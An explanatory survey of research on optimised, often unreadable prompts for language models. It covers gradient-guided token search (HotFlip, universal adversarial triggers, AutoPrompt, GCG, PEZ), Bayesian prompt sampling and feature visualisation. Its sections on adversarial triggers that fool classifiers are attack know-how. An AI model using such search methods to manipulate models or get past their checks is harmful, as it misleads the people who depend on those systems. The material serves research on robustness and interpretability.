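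Suppose a sentiment classifier adds up a score for each word, with 3 for "excellent", 0.5 for "plot" and 0 for "the" and "is". "The plot is excellent" scores 3.5, which the logistic function converts to a probability of 1/(1 + e^−3.5), or 0.97, for "positive". "Is excellent the plot" scores the same. The classifier is unsure only when the scores add up to about zero, and bad grammar doesn't make that happen. Real networks are more sensitive to word order, but the RoBERTa results suggest that they often behave similarly.

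General remedies for overconfidence don't help much, because they also concern ordinary text. Gupta and colleagues tried three methods that bring a classifier's confidence closer to its accuracy. The best of them cut the average mismatch from 0.11 to 0.05, but the share of predictions that stayed the same after reordering fell only slightly, from 82.4% to between 80.4% and 81.9%. Feng and colleagues checked whether their model had trained for too long, and found that input reduction gave similar results with versions saved earlier in training.

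What does help is putting odd text into the training data. Feng and colleagues trained their models further to maximise

sum of log P(y | x) over ordinary text + λ × sum of H over reduced text

where H is the entropy of the predicted labels, which is highest when all labels are equally probable, and λ sets how much this counts. Accuracy on ordinary text hardly changed. The Tesla question now shrank only to "spend Astor money on ?", with a confidence of 0.52, and people's score on reduced paragraph questions rose from 31.7 to 51.6. Training on randomly shortened text brought no such improvement.

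Sinha and colleagues used the same idea with shuffled pairs. The share of pairs with at least one correctly labelled shuffle fell from 98.4% to 32.8%, while ordinary accuracy went from 90.5% to 90.8%. A model that gave every shuffled pair the same label would also score about a third, so the remaining 32.8% may not depend on the words at all.

Gupta and colleagues compared this approach with adding an extra label, "invalid".

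| Method | Inference: ordinary accuracy | Inference: invalid text caught | Film reviews: ordinary accuracy | Film reviews: invalid text caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject when confidence is low | 83.4% | 58.0% | 90.4% | 35.8% |
| Train for high entropy, then reject when confidence is low | 86.1% | 89.2% | 92.7% | 95.4% |
| Train with an "invalid" label | 85.4% | 97.1% | 92.8% | 96.4% |

The extra label lowered ordinary accuracy by one or two percentage points. Training on one kind of damage could also help against others. But these tests used fixed methods of damaging text, and a program that searched for text the classifier accepts might well find some that those methods don't produce.

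This failure differs from relying on a non-robust feature. A non-robust feature lets a prediction change when people see no change that matters, whereas with shuffled text the prediction stays the same even though people see that most of the meaning is gone. The remedies also differ, since adversarial training makes a model less sensitive to small changes, while entropy training makes it more sensitive to large ones. High confidence on a garbled string is therefore no evidence on its own that the string contains non-robust features. The two problems can occur together, though, because where training has not limited confidence, a search program can raise it with any pattern that works, including fragile ones.

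### Sentences that language models rate too highly

A language model's probability for a whole text, the prior, should be less prone to this problem. The probabilities of all possible texts add up to one, so training that raises the probability of real sentences must lower the total probability of all other texts. *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (Golan, Siegelman and colleagues, 2022) measured how closely such probabilities from nine models follow human judgement. In the study, 100 native English speakers read pairs of eight-word sentences and chose the one they would be "more likely to encounter in the world". The simplest model used counts of two-word sequences, and the strongest were neural networks such as GPT-2 and RoBERTa.

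Random pairs of sentences from Reddit did little to distinguish the models that Golan and colleagues compared. Any two models preferred the same sentence in 84.5% of the pairs on average, and even the model based on two-word counts predicted people's choices better than chance. The researchers therefore looked for controversial pairs, on which two models disagree strongly. In one such pair, GPT-2 gave "Where is Vernon Roche when you need him." a log-probability of −32.3 and "Rust is generally caused by salt and sand." only −50.7. ELECTRA, a network trained to detect replaced words, preferred the sentence about rust, as did all ten people who saw the pair.

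Real sentences limit how far two models can disagree, so the experimenters also had a program write new ones. It starts from a natural sentence n and replaces words one after another to find a sentence s that solves

minimise P_B(s), subject to P_A(s) ≥ P_A(n)

The program changes a sentence to make it as improbable as possible for model B while keeping it at least as probable as the original for model A. Starting from "Luke has a ton of experience with winning", with ELECTRA as A and GPT-2 as B, the program arrived at "Nothing has a world of excitement and joys". With the roles swapped, it produced "Diddy has a wealth of experience with grappling". The search doesn't use human judgements. If two models disagree about which sentence in a pair is more probable, at least one must be wrong, and human judgements are then used to determine which.

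GPT-2 matched people best over the whole experiment, followed by RoBERTa and ELECTRA, with the word-count models last. But it still predicted a person's choices less well than the other participants' choices did, and some of its errors were large. For example, it rated "Anybody can behead a rattles an an antelope." about 40 billion times as probable as "You can reach his stories on an instant.", and all ten people disagreed.

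The test most relevant to unreadable prompts pairs each natural sentence with a program's rewrite of it. GPT-2 gave "I always cover for him and make excuses." a log-probability of −36.5 and the rewrite, "We either wish for it or ourselves do.", a slightly higher −36.2. All ten people preferred the original. For each of the nine models, people systematically preferred the natural sentence in pairs where that model was A, the one that accepts the rewrite. Even a simple B model based on two-word counts could steer the program towards sentences that GPT-2 accepted and people rejected.

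So a search program can find text that a language model overrates even when the measure is naturalness. But the errors are milder than with classifiers. Most of the sentences GPT-2 overrated have recognisable English words in a partly grammatical order, unlike the question reduced to "did". Later analysis by Golan and colleagues suggests one reason for the errors: GPT-2 was more likely than people to give the higher rating to sentences whose words were only loosely related in meaning.

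The participants also saw every sentence without context, which could make some sentences seem odder than they are. In *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts* (2026), people rate how much a sentence makes sense from 1 to 7, first alone and then with a context written by a language model. Ratings like these would help to separate sentences that make no sense in any context from those that only need one.

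### What newer models do with odd text

Large language models can still extract much of the information in shuffled text. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) gave models the written reasoning for problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for American school students, and had them extract the answers. Accuracy was between 62% and 90%, depending on the setting, when the words of the reasoning were shuffled, and below 3% when each word was replaced by a random one drawn in proportion to its usual frequency. The models could therefore get most of what they needed from the words without their order. This ability seems to come from the initial training on text, since it was already present before any reasoning training.

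People and models may be good at different parts of reading scrambled text. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) scrambled the characters in Chinese, Japanese and Korean idioms that have only one conventional order. Models frequently explained the meaning correctly but failed to restore the order, which people can often do.

Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, tested whether grammatical patterns alone can trigger an answer. They replaced every word of "Where is Paris located?" except "Paris" with a random word of the same grammatical type. A model still answered "France" to the resulting question, "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" They interpret this as reliance on the sentence pattern, but a person who couldn't understand the question could also reasonably guess "France" from the word "Paris".

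Shaib and colleagues' controlled experiment is more convincing. They trained OLMo-2, a family of open models, on facts from several subject areas, with a distinct sentence pattern for each area. With the patterns used in training, the models completed 92% to 94% of the facts correctly. Reversing the meaning by swapping key words for their opposites hardly mattered (90% to 93%), but making the sentences nonsense with random words of the right type cut the score to between 13% and 24%. This is almost the reverse of how the older classifiers behaved. Results for commercial models were mixed. On patterns where GPT-4o had succeeded with the normal wording, it still classified 50% of tweets and 89% of inference pairs correctly when the instruction was nonsense. But the text to be classified was intact, so GPT-4o may have worked out the task from that. Shaib and colleagues call their explanation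 speculative for GPT-4o because they don't know what text it was trained on.

Researchers disagree about whether model probabilities track human judgements of grammar. An earlier study asked models directly whether 80 sentences were grammatical and found a bias towards "yes". Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, reanalysed the same sentences using standard methods and concluded that the models capture human judgements well. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) objects that a low probability shows only that a sentence matches the training text poorly, not that the model has detected what is wrong with it. *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) reports that models trained only to predict text rarely produce truly meaningless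 sentences, such as "Let velvet measure tomorrow with raisins", and that the ability to separate meaning from grammar appears after a little further training on instructions.

Prins, Punzo and colleagues (2026), in *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?*, examined the objection about causes token by token. They used four small open models and pairs of sentences that differ in one or a few words, such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself". Each prompt labels one sentence grammatical and the other ungrammatical, either correctly or the wrong way round. A token's perplexity is 1 divided by its probability. They calculated how much of the total change in perplexity between the correctly labelled and swapped versions falls on the words that differ. Those words mattered more than others but never accounted for the whole change. In the grammar tests they accounted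 for at most about half of it, and some of the rest fell on the full stop.

Prins and colleagues conclude that the models also rely on cues other than the expected ones. The figure of one half should be interpreted carefully because it averages the shares of the differing words. With two such words, the shares add up to at most one, so the average cannot exceed one half. The figure also peaked at around 0.6 in a control test with invented words, where a single real word should have explained everything. The finding that high accuracy often went with the wrong token pattern doesn't depend on this average and is the stronger evidence.

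The clearest recent change is that some chatbots now object to nonsense prompts. According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, models from all vendors accepted such prompts at least half the time on a benchmark called BullshitBench until the third quarter of 2025. Towards the end of that year, Anthropic's Claude models began to object to more than 70% of them, well ahead of the GPT and Gemini models. Unlike a classifier with fixed labels, a chatbot can reply that a prompt makes no sense without any change in design. But the benchmark uses nonsense written by people, and a program that searches for prompts can select the strings to which the model does not object.

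## How a program searches for the most effective prompt

To make a network more confident that a picture shows a goldfish, a program computes the gradient, which lists how fast the confidence rises or falls as each pixel gets brighter. It then shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the confidence, and repeats this many times. A program searching for a prompt cannot shift a token slightly, so it has to replace the token with a different one, which is usually a large change.

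Trying every possible prompt is practical only when the prompts are very short. In *Language Model Features*, a series of experiments on what activates individual neurons, the smallest GPT-2 model could process all 50,257 of its tokens, each as a one-token prompt, in about two seconds. At that speed, all two-token prompts would take 28 hours and all three-token prompts about 160 years. Prompts in this research are commonly ten tokens long, and there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of that length.

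### Estimating the effect of a swap

A model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers (768 in the smallest GPT-2) that represents it in later calculations. A program can compute the gradient, which measures how the output would change if these numbers changed slightly, even though almost none of the resulting lists would correspond to a real token. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used the gradient to predict which replacement would have the largest effect.

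Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, write the prediction in terms of embeddings. The program tries to lower the loss L, which for a prompt is −log P(a|q), so a lower loss means a more probable target. If a slot in the prompt holds a token with embedding e, replacing it with a token whose embedding is e′ gives

change in L ≈ (e′ − e) · ∇L

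Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to e, and the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results.

Suppose a program is searching for a prompt that makes a passage about star formation more probable. The figures are invented, and each embedding has only two numbers. One slot in the prompt holds "the", with embedding (0.2, 0.1). The current loss is 5.0 and the gradient for that slot is (−2, 1), so the loss should fall if the first number rises or the second falls.

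| Replacement | Embedding | Estimated change in loss | Loss when tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| nebula | (1.0, −0.2) | −1.9 | 4.6 |
| icular | (0.9, 0.3) | −1.2 | 3.9 |
| of | (0.3, 0.2) | −0.1 | – |
| invoice | (−0.4, 0.5) | +1.6 | – |

For "nebula", the estimate is 0.8 × (−2) + (−0.3) × 1 = −1.9. If the shortlist holds two tokens, the program runs the model once with "nebula" in the slot and once with "icular", the end of words like "particular". The fragment lowers the loss more, from 5.0 to 3.9, which triples the probability of the target. The program keeps it, computes the gradient for the new prompt, and repeats the process.

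The estimates get the order wrong because the formula assumes that the loss changes at a constant rate from one token to another. This is accurate for tiny steps, but tokens are far apart. The program therefore uses the estimates only to draw up the shortlist. This still saves a lot of computation, because one forward and one backward pass provide estimates for every token in every slot, while testing every replacement would take half a million runs for a prompt with ten slots and a vocabulary of 50,000.

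### From single letters to whole prompts

Ebrahimi and colleagues wanted to fool classifiers, so their program looked for swaps that would raise the loss for the correct label. When it changed "mood" to "mooP" in a news report about a South African township's 100th birthday, the classifier's label changed from "World", with 57% confidence, to "Sci/Tech", with 95%. When the program swapped whole words, the replacement had to have a similar meaning and the same part of speech. Under those rules, the program could fool a film-review classifier on only 2% of the reviews the classifier had labelled correctly.

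Wallace and colleagues dropped such rules. They wanted a short string, or trigger, that would make a classifier mislabel any input it was placed in front of. Their program starts with "the" in every slot, then replaces the words from left to right, keeping several of the best versions as it goes (beam search). For film reviews it found "zoning tapping fiennes", which cut a classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. The trigger is strange partly because the experimenters had barred words that express sentiment, which might have given an obvious result. They describe no such ban for the inference task, where the word "nobody" made one model label 99.43% of the "follows" pairs as contradictions. So this kind of search can return an ordinary English word when one works best and the rules allow it.

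*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used the method to get BERT and RoBERTa to do tasks without further training. The program puts a few trigger tokens between a film review and a blank, and the model's guess for the blank determines the label. In each round, the program shortlists 10 or 100 replacements for a trigger token, tests them on a separate batch of reviews, and keeps the best. RoBERTa labelled 91.4% of reviews correctly with "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" after the review, compared with 85.2% with the hand-written "this movie was".

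This comparison gives the strange prompt an advantage, because the program also chose which words in the blank would count as positive or negative, whereas the hand-written prompt had only "fantastic" and "terrible". In the searches, allowing three such words per label instead of one raised RoBERTa's accuracy by about ten percentage points, more than the difference between the two prompts.

A widely used version today is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which dates from 2023 and considers all slots in every round. Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, applied it to ordinary text from Wikipedia. They let Pythia, a small open model, continue each passage, and then had a program look for a ten-token prompt that would produce exactly the same continuation. Each round has four steps:

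1. Compute the gradient for all ten slots.
2. For each slot, shortlist the 256 tokens with the best estimates.
3. Pick 256 swaps at random from the shortlists, each changing one slot.
4. Run the model on the 256 resulting prompts and keep the one with the lowest loss.

The program runs for up to 150 rounds, so it tests at most 38,400 prompts. One prompt it found begins "shareholders discontinued visual impairment schools" and ends with "lead", and the model continues it with "to a decline in the number of visually impaired students." The search succeeded for about half of roughly 5,000 continuations, and Rakotonirina and colleagues discarded the failures. Their examples therefore come only from successful searches, and a typical search may do worse.

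### Searching between the tokens

Alternatively, the program can ignore tokens at first and freely adjust a sequence of embeddings, called a soft prompt, as it would adjust pixels. Soft prompts are very effective, but nobody can type them, and they don't carry over to models with different embeddings. Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023) note in *Hard Prompts Made Easy* that replacing each finished embedding with the nearest token produces text but destroys much of the effect. This happens because the search doesn't keep the embeddings close to those of real tokens.

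Snapping to the nearest token after every step avoids this problem, but the search can get stuck. Imagine embeddings with a single number, tokens at 0 and 1, and steps of 0.1. A program that starts at 0 moves to 0.1, snaps back to 0, and never gets any further. PEZ, the method that Wen and colleagues propose, keeps the unsnapped embeddings in memory. With P for the soft prompt, P′ for the text and γ for the step size, each round consists of

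P′ = the tokens nearest to P

new P = P − γ ∇L(P′)

The program computes the gradient at real tokens but adds up the steps in the soft prompt. In the example, P passes the midpoint on the sixth step, and the text switches to the token at 1. *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024) describes a run of 3,000 such steps to find a caption for a picture, after which the program returned the prompt that matched the picture best.

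Wen and colleagues' results on film reviews give an idea of how much the restriction to real tokens reduces accuracy. GPT-2 Large classified 80.8% of the reviews correctly without a learned prompt, about 88% with PEZ, and 93.4% with a soft prompt. Two older methods that snap after every step scored 87.6% and 88.3%, so getting stuck can't have been a serious problem on this task. The prompts that PEZ found for pictures contain real words among gibberish. For example, the prompt for a picture of a campfire under the Milky Way contained "campfire" and "milkyway".

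### Feature visualisation for language models

*SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) describes another search through embeddings, using GPT-2 and related models. Rumbelow and Watkins presented their method as feature visualisation for language models. In image research, feature visualisation means adjusting random pixels to maximise the activity of part of a network, so that people can see what that part has learned. They give the example of a picture that maximises a classifier's output for "goldfish". It has scales and fins but does not show a single goldfish. If it had shown only water, the classifier's makers would know that the classifier had learned to detect the places where goldfish live.

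For text, Rumbelow and Watkins choose a completion, and their program adjusts the embeddings of a prompt to make that completion as probable as possible. A penalty and an explicit correction keep the embeddings close to those of real tokens. They note that, as with the goldfish, they are not optimising for realistic inputs. They think the method works only because tokens with related meanings tend to have similar embeddings. While checking this, they came across the under-trained tokens that gave the post its title.

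The comparison with the goldfish omits the help that image programs usually get. Researchers often have them smooth and rescale the picture during the search, because real photographs are mostly smooth and show objects at many sizes. *Language Model Features* describes these aids and finds no clear equivalent for embeddings. Smoothing may therefore do much to make the goldfish recognisable. A garbled prompt is more like the static that Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune obtained when their program changed individual pixels without these aids.

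A year later, *Fluent dreaming for language models* (2024) still described feature visualisation as unsuccessful for text-only models, because searching through tokens was difficult. In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) consider it practical if the search is designed for the purpose. They look for ten-token prompts that strongly activate chosen directions inside Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. Their program first builds prompts from tokens to which the model assigns high probability. It then improves them by swapping tokens, choosing some replacements with gradients and others from the model's predictions. It develops several groups of prompts separately so that one early success does not crowd out the others. This method found prompts that activated the directions more strongly than those found by GCG and two other methods.

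### What the procedure adds to unreadability

A search with ten slots has to return ten tokens, even if six would be enough, and Rakotonirina and colleagues suspect that some of the tokens are only filler. More slots can also lower the loss without making the prompt more useful. When Wen and colleagues allowed longer prompts for images, the loss kept falling, but the generated images did not keep getting closer to the originals, and prompts of 16 tokens worked best.

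Changing one token at a time makes it hard to assemble words and phrases. For example, a vocabulary might have no single token for "protostar", so the word has to be built from "prot" and "ostar". Adding either piece alone might raise the loss slightly, even if adding both would lower it a lot. GCG would then choose "prot" only if the other 255 candidates in that round were even worse. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026), a project that builds on the work of Wallace and colleagues, attributes the nonsensical phrases in longer triggers to updating tokens separately. Beam search can help because it keeps several unfinished versions, but Wallace and colleagues found that it helped substantially only for reading comprehension and hardly at all for classifiers.

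Because of these limits, a search often ends at a local optimum, a prompt that no single swap can improve even though much better prompts exist. The garbled request about star formation that Melamed and colleagues found is an example. Its divergence was 4.4, while the original request scores zero, the lowest possible value, so the best prompt in that experiment was readable and the program didn't find it. The original was the best prompt only because the target was its own whole range of answers. When the target is one fixed sentence, a garbled prompt can work much better than a readable one.

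Programs do not always find the best prompt, and the quality of the result can depend on the starting string. Melamed and colleagues ran GCG from arbitrary tokens and from GPT-4's guess at the original request, and the readable start led to the closer match in 90% of cases. From arbitrary tokens, GCG did only about as well as GPT-4's unoptimised guess. Cardoso and colleagues also saw parallel runs of GCG end with very different losses. Wallace and colleagues, however, found that repeated searches ended with similar losses, and concluded that many different triggers work. The difference probably comes from the tasks, since pushing a classifier towards one of a few labels is much easier than matching the wording of 100 answers.

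The starting string also affects how readable the result is. Nando Tezoh and colleagues ran GCG on 371 questions with short answers, once from random tokens and once from a readable question. To get the readable questions, they trained a model to write a question backwards from its answer. The readable start made the final prompts more fluent but left the probability of the answers about the same. Some of the garbling in GCG prompts is therefore left over from the random start and isn't needed to make the answer probable. But even the prompts from readable starts were far less fluent than real questions, so the search must also have damaged readable text.

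But search errors probably don't fully explain why the prompts are unreadable. For one-token inputs, *Language Model Features* compares gradient descent with a search over every token, which finds the best one without depending on a starting string. For the first four neurons in an early layer of GPT-2, the best tokens were "Pwr", "Claud", "Peb" and "View". Gradient descent missed all four and returned "for", "im", "G" and "$". The best tokens are at least as odd as the ones gradient descent returned. This is limited evidence, because activating a neuron is a different goal from producing a target text, and one-token inputs can't show whether longer ones would be grammatical.

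PEZ can change every slot in a single step, yet Wen and colleagues report that none of the methods they compared, including PEZ, produced coherent English prompts for classifying text, so one-token changes are not the whole explanation either. PEZ and GCG both use a loss that gives little or no weight to whether the prompt reads naturally. Wen and colleagues gave fluency a weight of 0.003. GCG normally gives it none, so nothing in its loss favors "nebula" over "icular" when the fragment makes the target more probable.

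## Why a search without a prior ends in unreadable text

Even a search that always found the prompt with the highest likelihood would often return unreadable text. A vocabulary allows far more unreadable strings than readable ones, and a search by likelihood alone gives no preference to the readable ones.

### Counting the candidates

GPT-2's 50,257 tokens can form 50,257¹⁰ strings of ten tokens, or about 10⁴⁷. Suppose readable text has a perplexity of 30 or less. Each readable string then has a prior of at least (1/30)¹⁰. The priors of all ten-token strings add up to one, so at most 30¹⁰, or about 6 × 10¹⁴, of them can be readable. That leaves more than 10³² unreadable strings for each readable one.

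A higher perplexity limit changes little. *Fluent dreaming for language models* reports that twelve-token extracts from Pythia's training text have a typical perplexity of about 40, and that two standard deviations above the average is only about 365. With a limit of 400, up to 10²⁶ ten-token strings could count as readable, or one in 10²¹ of all such strings.

Suppose only one unreadable string in 10²⁵ gives the target a probability above 0.5. Then 10²² unreadable prompts work, compared with at most 6 × 10¹⁴ readable ones, even if every readable prompt works.

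This shows that most of the prompts that work are unreadable, but not that the best one is. That also requires the likelihoods of unreadable strings to vary enough. If log-likelihoods follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the highest of N independent values is roughly σ × √(2 ln N) above the average. That is 8.2σ for 6 × 10¹⁴ strings and 14.7σ for 10⁴⁷. Unreadable strings could therefore be six standard deviations worse on average and still include the best prompt.

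In an invented example, the target is a long passage whose log-probability averages −150 after a readable prompt and −200 after an unreadable one. If both groups have a standard deviation of 10, the best readable prompt reaches about −68 and the best unreadable one about −53, because there are far more unreadable prompts. If the standard deviation of the unreadable group is only 8, its best prompt reaches about −82, which is lower than the best readable one. Real likelihoods are not independent and need not follow a bell curve, but the argument always depends on some assumption about their spread. It would fail for a model that responded to all gibberish the same way, for instance by asking what the user meant.

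A search without a prior need not end in unreadable text when a readable prompt already works almost perfectly, because no likelihood can exceed 1. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained a model to write prompts that make Llama 3.1 8B produce a given text. In some training runs, it learned mainly to write "repeat after me" followed by the text itself. An unreadable string could do only slightly better than such a prompt, although a search limited to ten tokens could not fit a long target into its prompt.

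### Adding the prior

In August 2026, Nando Tezoh and colleagues argued that unreadable prompts that work, which they call pseudoprompts, arise because the search for the highest likelihood is ill-posed. A problem is ill-posed if it has no solution, has several, or has one that changes drastically when the data change slightly. A best ten-token prompt always exists because the number of candidates is finite. But many others may be almost as good, and a slight change to the target could make a completely different string the best one.

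Their method, BayesPrompt, adds the prior to the loss:

loss = −log P(a|q) − log P(q)

The prompt with the lowest loss is therefore the one with the highest posterior.

For a ten-token prompt, the second term is 34 at a perplexity of 30 and averages at least 108 for random tokens. An unreadable string's second term is therefore about 74 higher. If a short answer has a probability of 0.01 after a real question, the first term is only 4.6, and a string that made the answer certain would lower that term by 4.6 at most. So for short answers, the best prompt under this loss should be readable.

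The prior matters less when the target contains more information. For the request about star formation, the garbled string had a lead of about 12 over GPT-4's paraphrase, averaged over 100 answers. If all 100 answers count as evidence about one prompt, Bayes' rule adds up their log-likelihoods but includes the prior only once. The garbled string would then lead by about 1,200, and a handicap of 74 would hardly matter. The original request would still beat both. (Melamed and colleagues did try a fluency penalty, and it did not bring their prompts closer to the original.)

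### Sampling prompts from the posterior

Instead of looking for the single best prompt, Nando Tezoh and colleagues draw samples from the posterior with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard statistical method. The program makes random edits to a prompt and sometimes accepts one that makes it worse. If it runs for long enough, it visits each prompt in proportion to its posterior probability. Each step works as follows:

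1. Choose a replacement (60% of the time), an insertion (20%) or a deletion (20%).
2. Pick a random position. For a replacement or insertion, draw the new token from a language model's predictions for that position.
3. Accept the edited prompt q′ with probability α, and otherwise keep the old prompt q.

α = min( 1, [π(q′) × Q(q|q′)] / [π(q) × Q(q′|q)] )

Here π(q) is the likelihood of q times its prior, and Q(q′|q) is the probability of proposing q′ when the current prompt is q. The Q terms correct for the program proposing common words more often than rare ones.

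When the program replaces one token using an ordinary left-to-right model, most of the formula cancels because the new token's probability after the preceding words is a factor of both π(q′) and Q(q′|q). This leaves the change in the probability of the later words, multiplied by the change in the probability of the answer. Suppose the edit turns "who won the race" into "who lost the race". If the later words become 0.8 times as probable and the answer 0.1 times as probable, the program accepts the edit 8% of the time. It would hardly ever propose a fragment such as "icular" after "who".

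### Models that run backwards

A sampler that started from gibberish could take an extremely long time to reach ordinary questions. Nando Tezoh and colleagues therefore start it from a question written by a reverse language model, which predicts each token from the tokens after it. They train this model in the usual way, but on texts with the token order reversed. Given an answer, the model in effect samples a question from an estimate of the posterior, without any search.

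Yin, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *LEDOM*, trained reverse models with up to seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) from scratch on 435 billion tokens. Given a calculation that someone who eats three eggs a day eats 21 in a week, the reverse model wrote a word problem to fit it, about a cat that loves eggs. It was worse than a matching forward model at many ordinary tasks. On one set of trivia questions, it answered 39% correctly, while the forward model answered 57% correctly.

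The reverse model also had a higher loss, perhaps because networks learn the forward direction more easily. This explanation is more likely than Yin and colleagues' suggestion that a token's left context is more informative on average than its right context. Their suggestion cannot be true of the real probabilities, because multiplying them in either direction gives the same probability for the whole text.

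How well a reverse model can recover a prompt depends on how much the output reveals. Writing H for entropy, the average uncertainty about a text, Yin and colleagues use the identity

H(a|q) − H(q|a) = H(a) − H(q)

If outputs vary more than prompts do, it is easier to predict the prompt from the output than the output from the prompt. The opposite is true of a short answer such as "Roger Federer", which could follow thousands of questions.

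With longer outputs, *PTP* reports fairly accurate recovery. Its inverse model trained first on text that the target model generated from every token in its vocabulary, and then on 400 real prompts with their responses. On 100 further prompts it scored 65 out of 100 for exact matches, while a method that evolves candidate prompts with the help of a language model scored 0.6. The exact-match score probably does not count whole prompts, because the score for overlapping tokens (64) could not then be lower. The inverse model also learned something about the prior, because the 400 real prompts were examples of what people write.

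### Results on 371 questions

Nando Tezoh and colleagues tested BayesPrompt on 371 question-answer pairs from NQ-Open, a collection of questions with short answers. They further trained two copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model, one on the questions and answers in normal order and the other on the reversed text. They compared BayesPrompt with GCG, GCG using the loss that includes the prior, and PEZ. The table compares each method's prompts with the real questions.

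| Method | Starting prompt | Probability of the answer | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Random tokens | Much higher | Far lower |
| GCG | Reverse model's question | Much higher | Lower, but better than from random tokens |
| PEZ | Random tokens | Similar | Far lower |
| PEZ | Reverse model's question | Similar | Lower, but better than from random tokens |
| GCG with prior | Random tokens | Similar | Far lower |
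| GCG with prior | Reverse model's question | Lower | Somewhat lower |
| BayesPrompt sampler | Reverse model's question | Slightly lower | Closest to the real questions |

A language model also judged which method's question would most naturally lead to the answer, and chose the sampler's in 329 of 371 cases. The comparison favored the sampler, because the other methods had started from random tokens and the judge was instructed to consider naturalness and non-English characters. GCG with the prior and a readable start was the only serious competitor, and Nando Tezoh and colleagues describe the sampler's advantage over it as slight.

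The samples also show that fluency does not guarantee a good question. For a question about Wimbledon titles, the sampler produced "who won the world's best men's player award in 2018 tennis wikipedia page", which still leads to Roger Federer. For a question about the two sides in the First World War, it produced "was the and fought in ww1 together too?", with "France" listed as the answer.

The sampler also may not have explored the posterior thoroughly, since it accepted only about 2% of its edits. Nando Tezoh and colleagues conclude that it mixes well, or moves freely among probable prompts, because runs with forward and reverse proposals ended with similar average losses. But both kinds of run began with questions from the reverse model, so their losses might have been similar even if neither moved far. Runs from very different starting prompts would be a better test.

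### Why adding the prior was not enough

When GCG with the prior started from random tokens, it still produced prompts such as "pua Federawre yakkenpreuddel", even though its loss penalised gibberish. These prompts made the answers about as probable as the real questions did but were far less fluent, so the real questions had a better loss, and the search failed to find anything comparable. Without the prior, the garbled prompts had a better loss than the real questions. Unreadable prompts can therefore come from the loss or from the search, and fixing only the loss is not enough to prevent them.

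The search probably fails because GCG changes one token at a time, while a word's prior depends on its neighbours. In a string of ten random tokens, changing one to "won" does little to raise the prior unless "who" already comes before it and something like "the race" comes after it. Starting from readable text avoids the problem because the neighbours already make sense.

Cardoso and colleagues searched for prompts that activate features inside Gemma 2 2B, using GCG with a fluency penalty at four weights. Higher weights led to weaker activation, which counts against the idea that the penalty helps the search by steering it away from gibberish. Starting from a readable prompt led to stronger activation than starting from a random one in 62% of cases.

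### Trading activation against fluency

An interpretability researcher, who studies what the parts of a network do, may want to know which text most strongly activates a particular neuron. Real text is one place to look, but the strongest trigger may be rare or absent there. *Fluent dreaming for language models* describes a search that maximises

activation − λ × average negative log-probability per token

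The second part is the logarithm of the perplexity. A larger λ gives more fluent prompts. No single value suits every neuron, so the program keeps eight prompts, each with its own λ between 0.1 and 10, and returns a range of compromises.

The same search can make a chosen word the model's next prediction. For "grand", the program barred prompts that already contained the word and found these, among others:

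| Prompt | Perplexity | Probability of "grand" relative to its strongest rival |
|---|---|---|
| Community Center and Northwinds ISD, speaks during the | 47 | 0.1 |
| Retail Center, Tradewinds Kona, speaks during its | 115 | 32 |
| Care Store of Broad Fair Holdings Kona, speaks during its | 1,481 | 130 |

The model presumably predicts a grand opening. Most of the improvement comes between the first and second prompts, with a modest loss of fluency. After that, perplexity rises about thirteenfold while the ratio only quadruples.

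The search has no general advantage over real text once its prompts have to be fluent. It found stronger triggers for random directions in the activations of Pythia 12B than a scan of 100 million tokens of real text did, but the scan did slightly better when the search was limited to prompts with a perplexity below about 400.

*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to 205 features found by sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break a model's internal activity down into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. It also tested two new versions of the search. In one, GPT-4o occasionally rewrites the prompts. In the other, the program keeps the tokens that activate the feature most, and a second model fills in text around them. Both versions usually beat the original search, and all three found prompts that activated about 95%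 of the features more strongly than the best examples from real text did.

However, Graham and colleagues set loose limits on fluency in this comparison, accepting perplexities from about 20 to 8,100. They set a lower limit because very predictable text is often one word repeated. People's ratings of fluency closely matched the model's on a sample of texts, but a prompt near the upper limit can be very hard to read.

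### What readable and unreadable prompts reveal

One neuron in Pythia 12B responds to phrases that introduce examples. "Use this to program to a specific frequency, so for example" has a perplexity of about 32 and an activation of 7.3. A researcher learns from such prompts what the neuron probably does with ordinary text. But a fluent sentence also has a topic, a style and a grammatical structure, any of which might contribute to the activation.

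Less natural prompts help separate the causes. The neuron also responds to the misspelling "exmaple" and to the Spanish "ejemplo". It responds strongly to "example f.ie.", which suggests it adds up evidence from several phrases a writer would normally use one at a time. Researchers would be unlikely to discover this from real text, where such combinations rarely occur.

The strongest prompts also show only part of what the neuron does. Activations above 5 almost always came from phrases about examples, but many other prompts produced activations up to 5. The highest activation in each of sixty runs ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, so a researcher who ran the search only once might have missed the pattern.

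Readable prompts can correct a wrong description. For one feature studied by Graham and colleagues, examples from real text suggested that it responds to recent celebrities, but the search found that famous people from the past activate it more strongly. For another, an automatically written description misled GPT-4o, while the search found that the feature responds mostly to the number "1".

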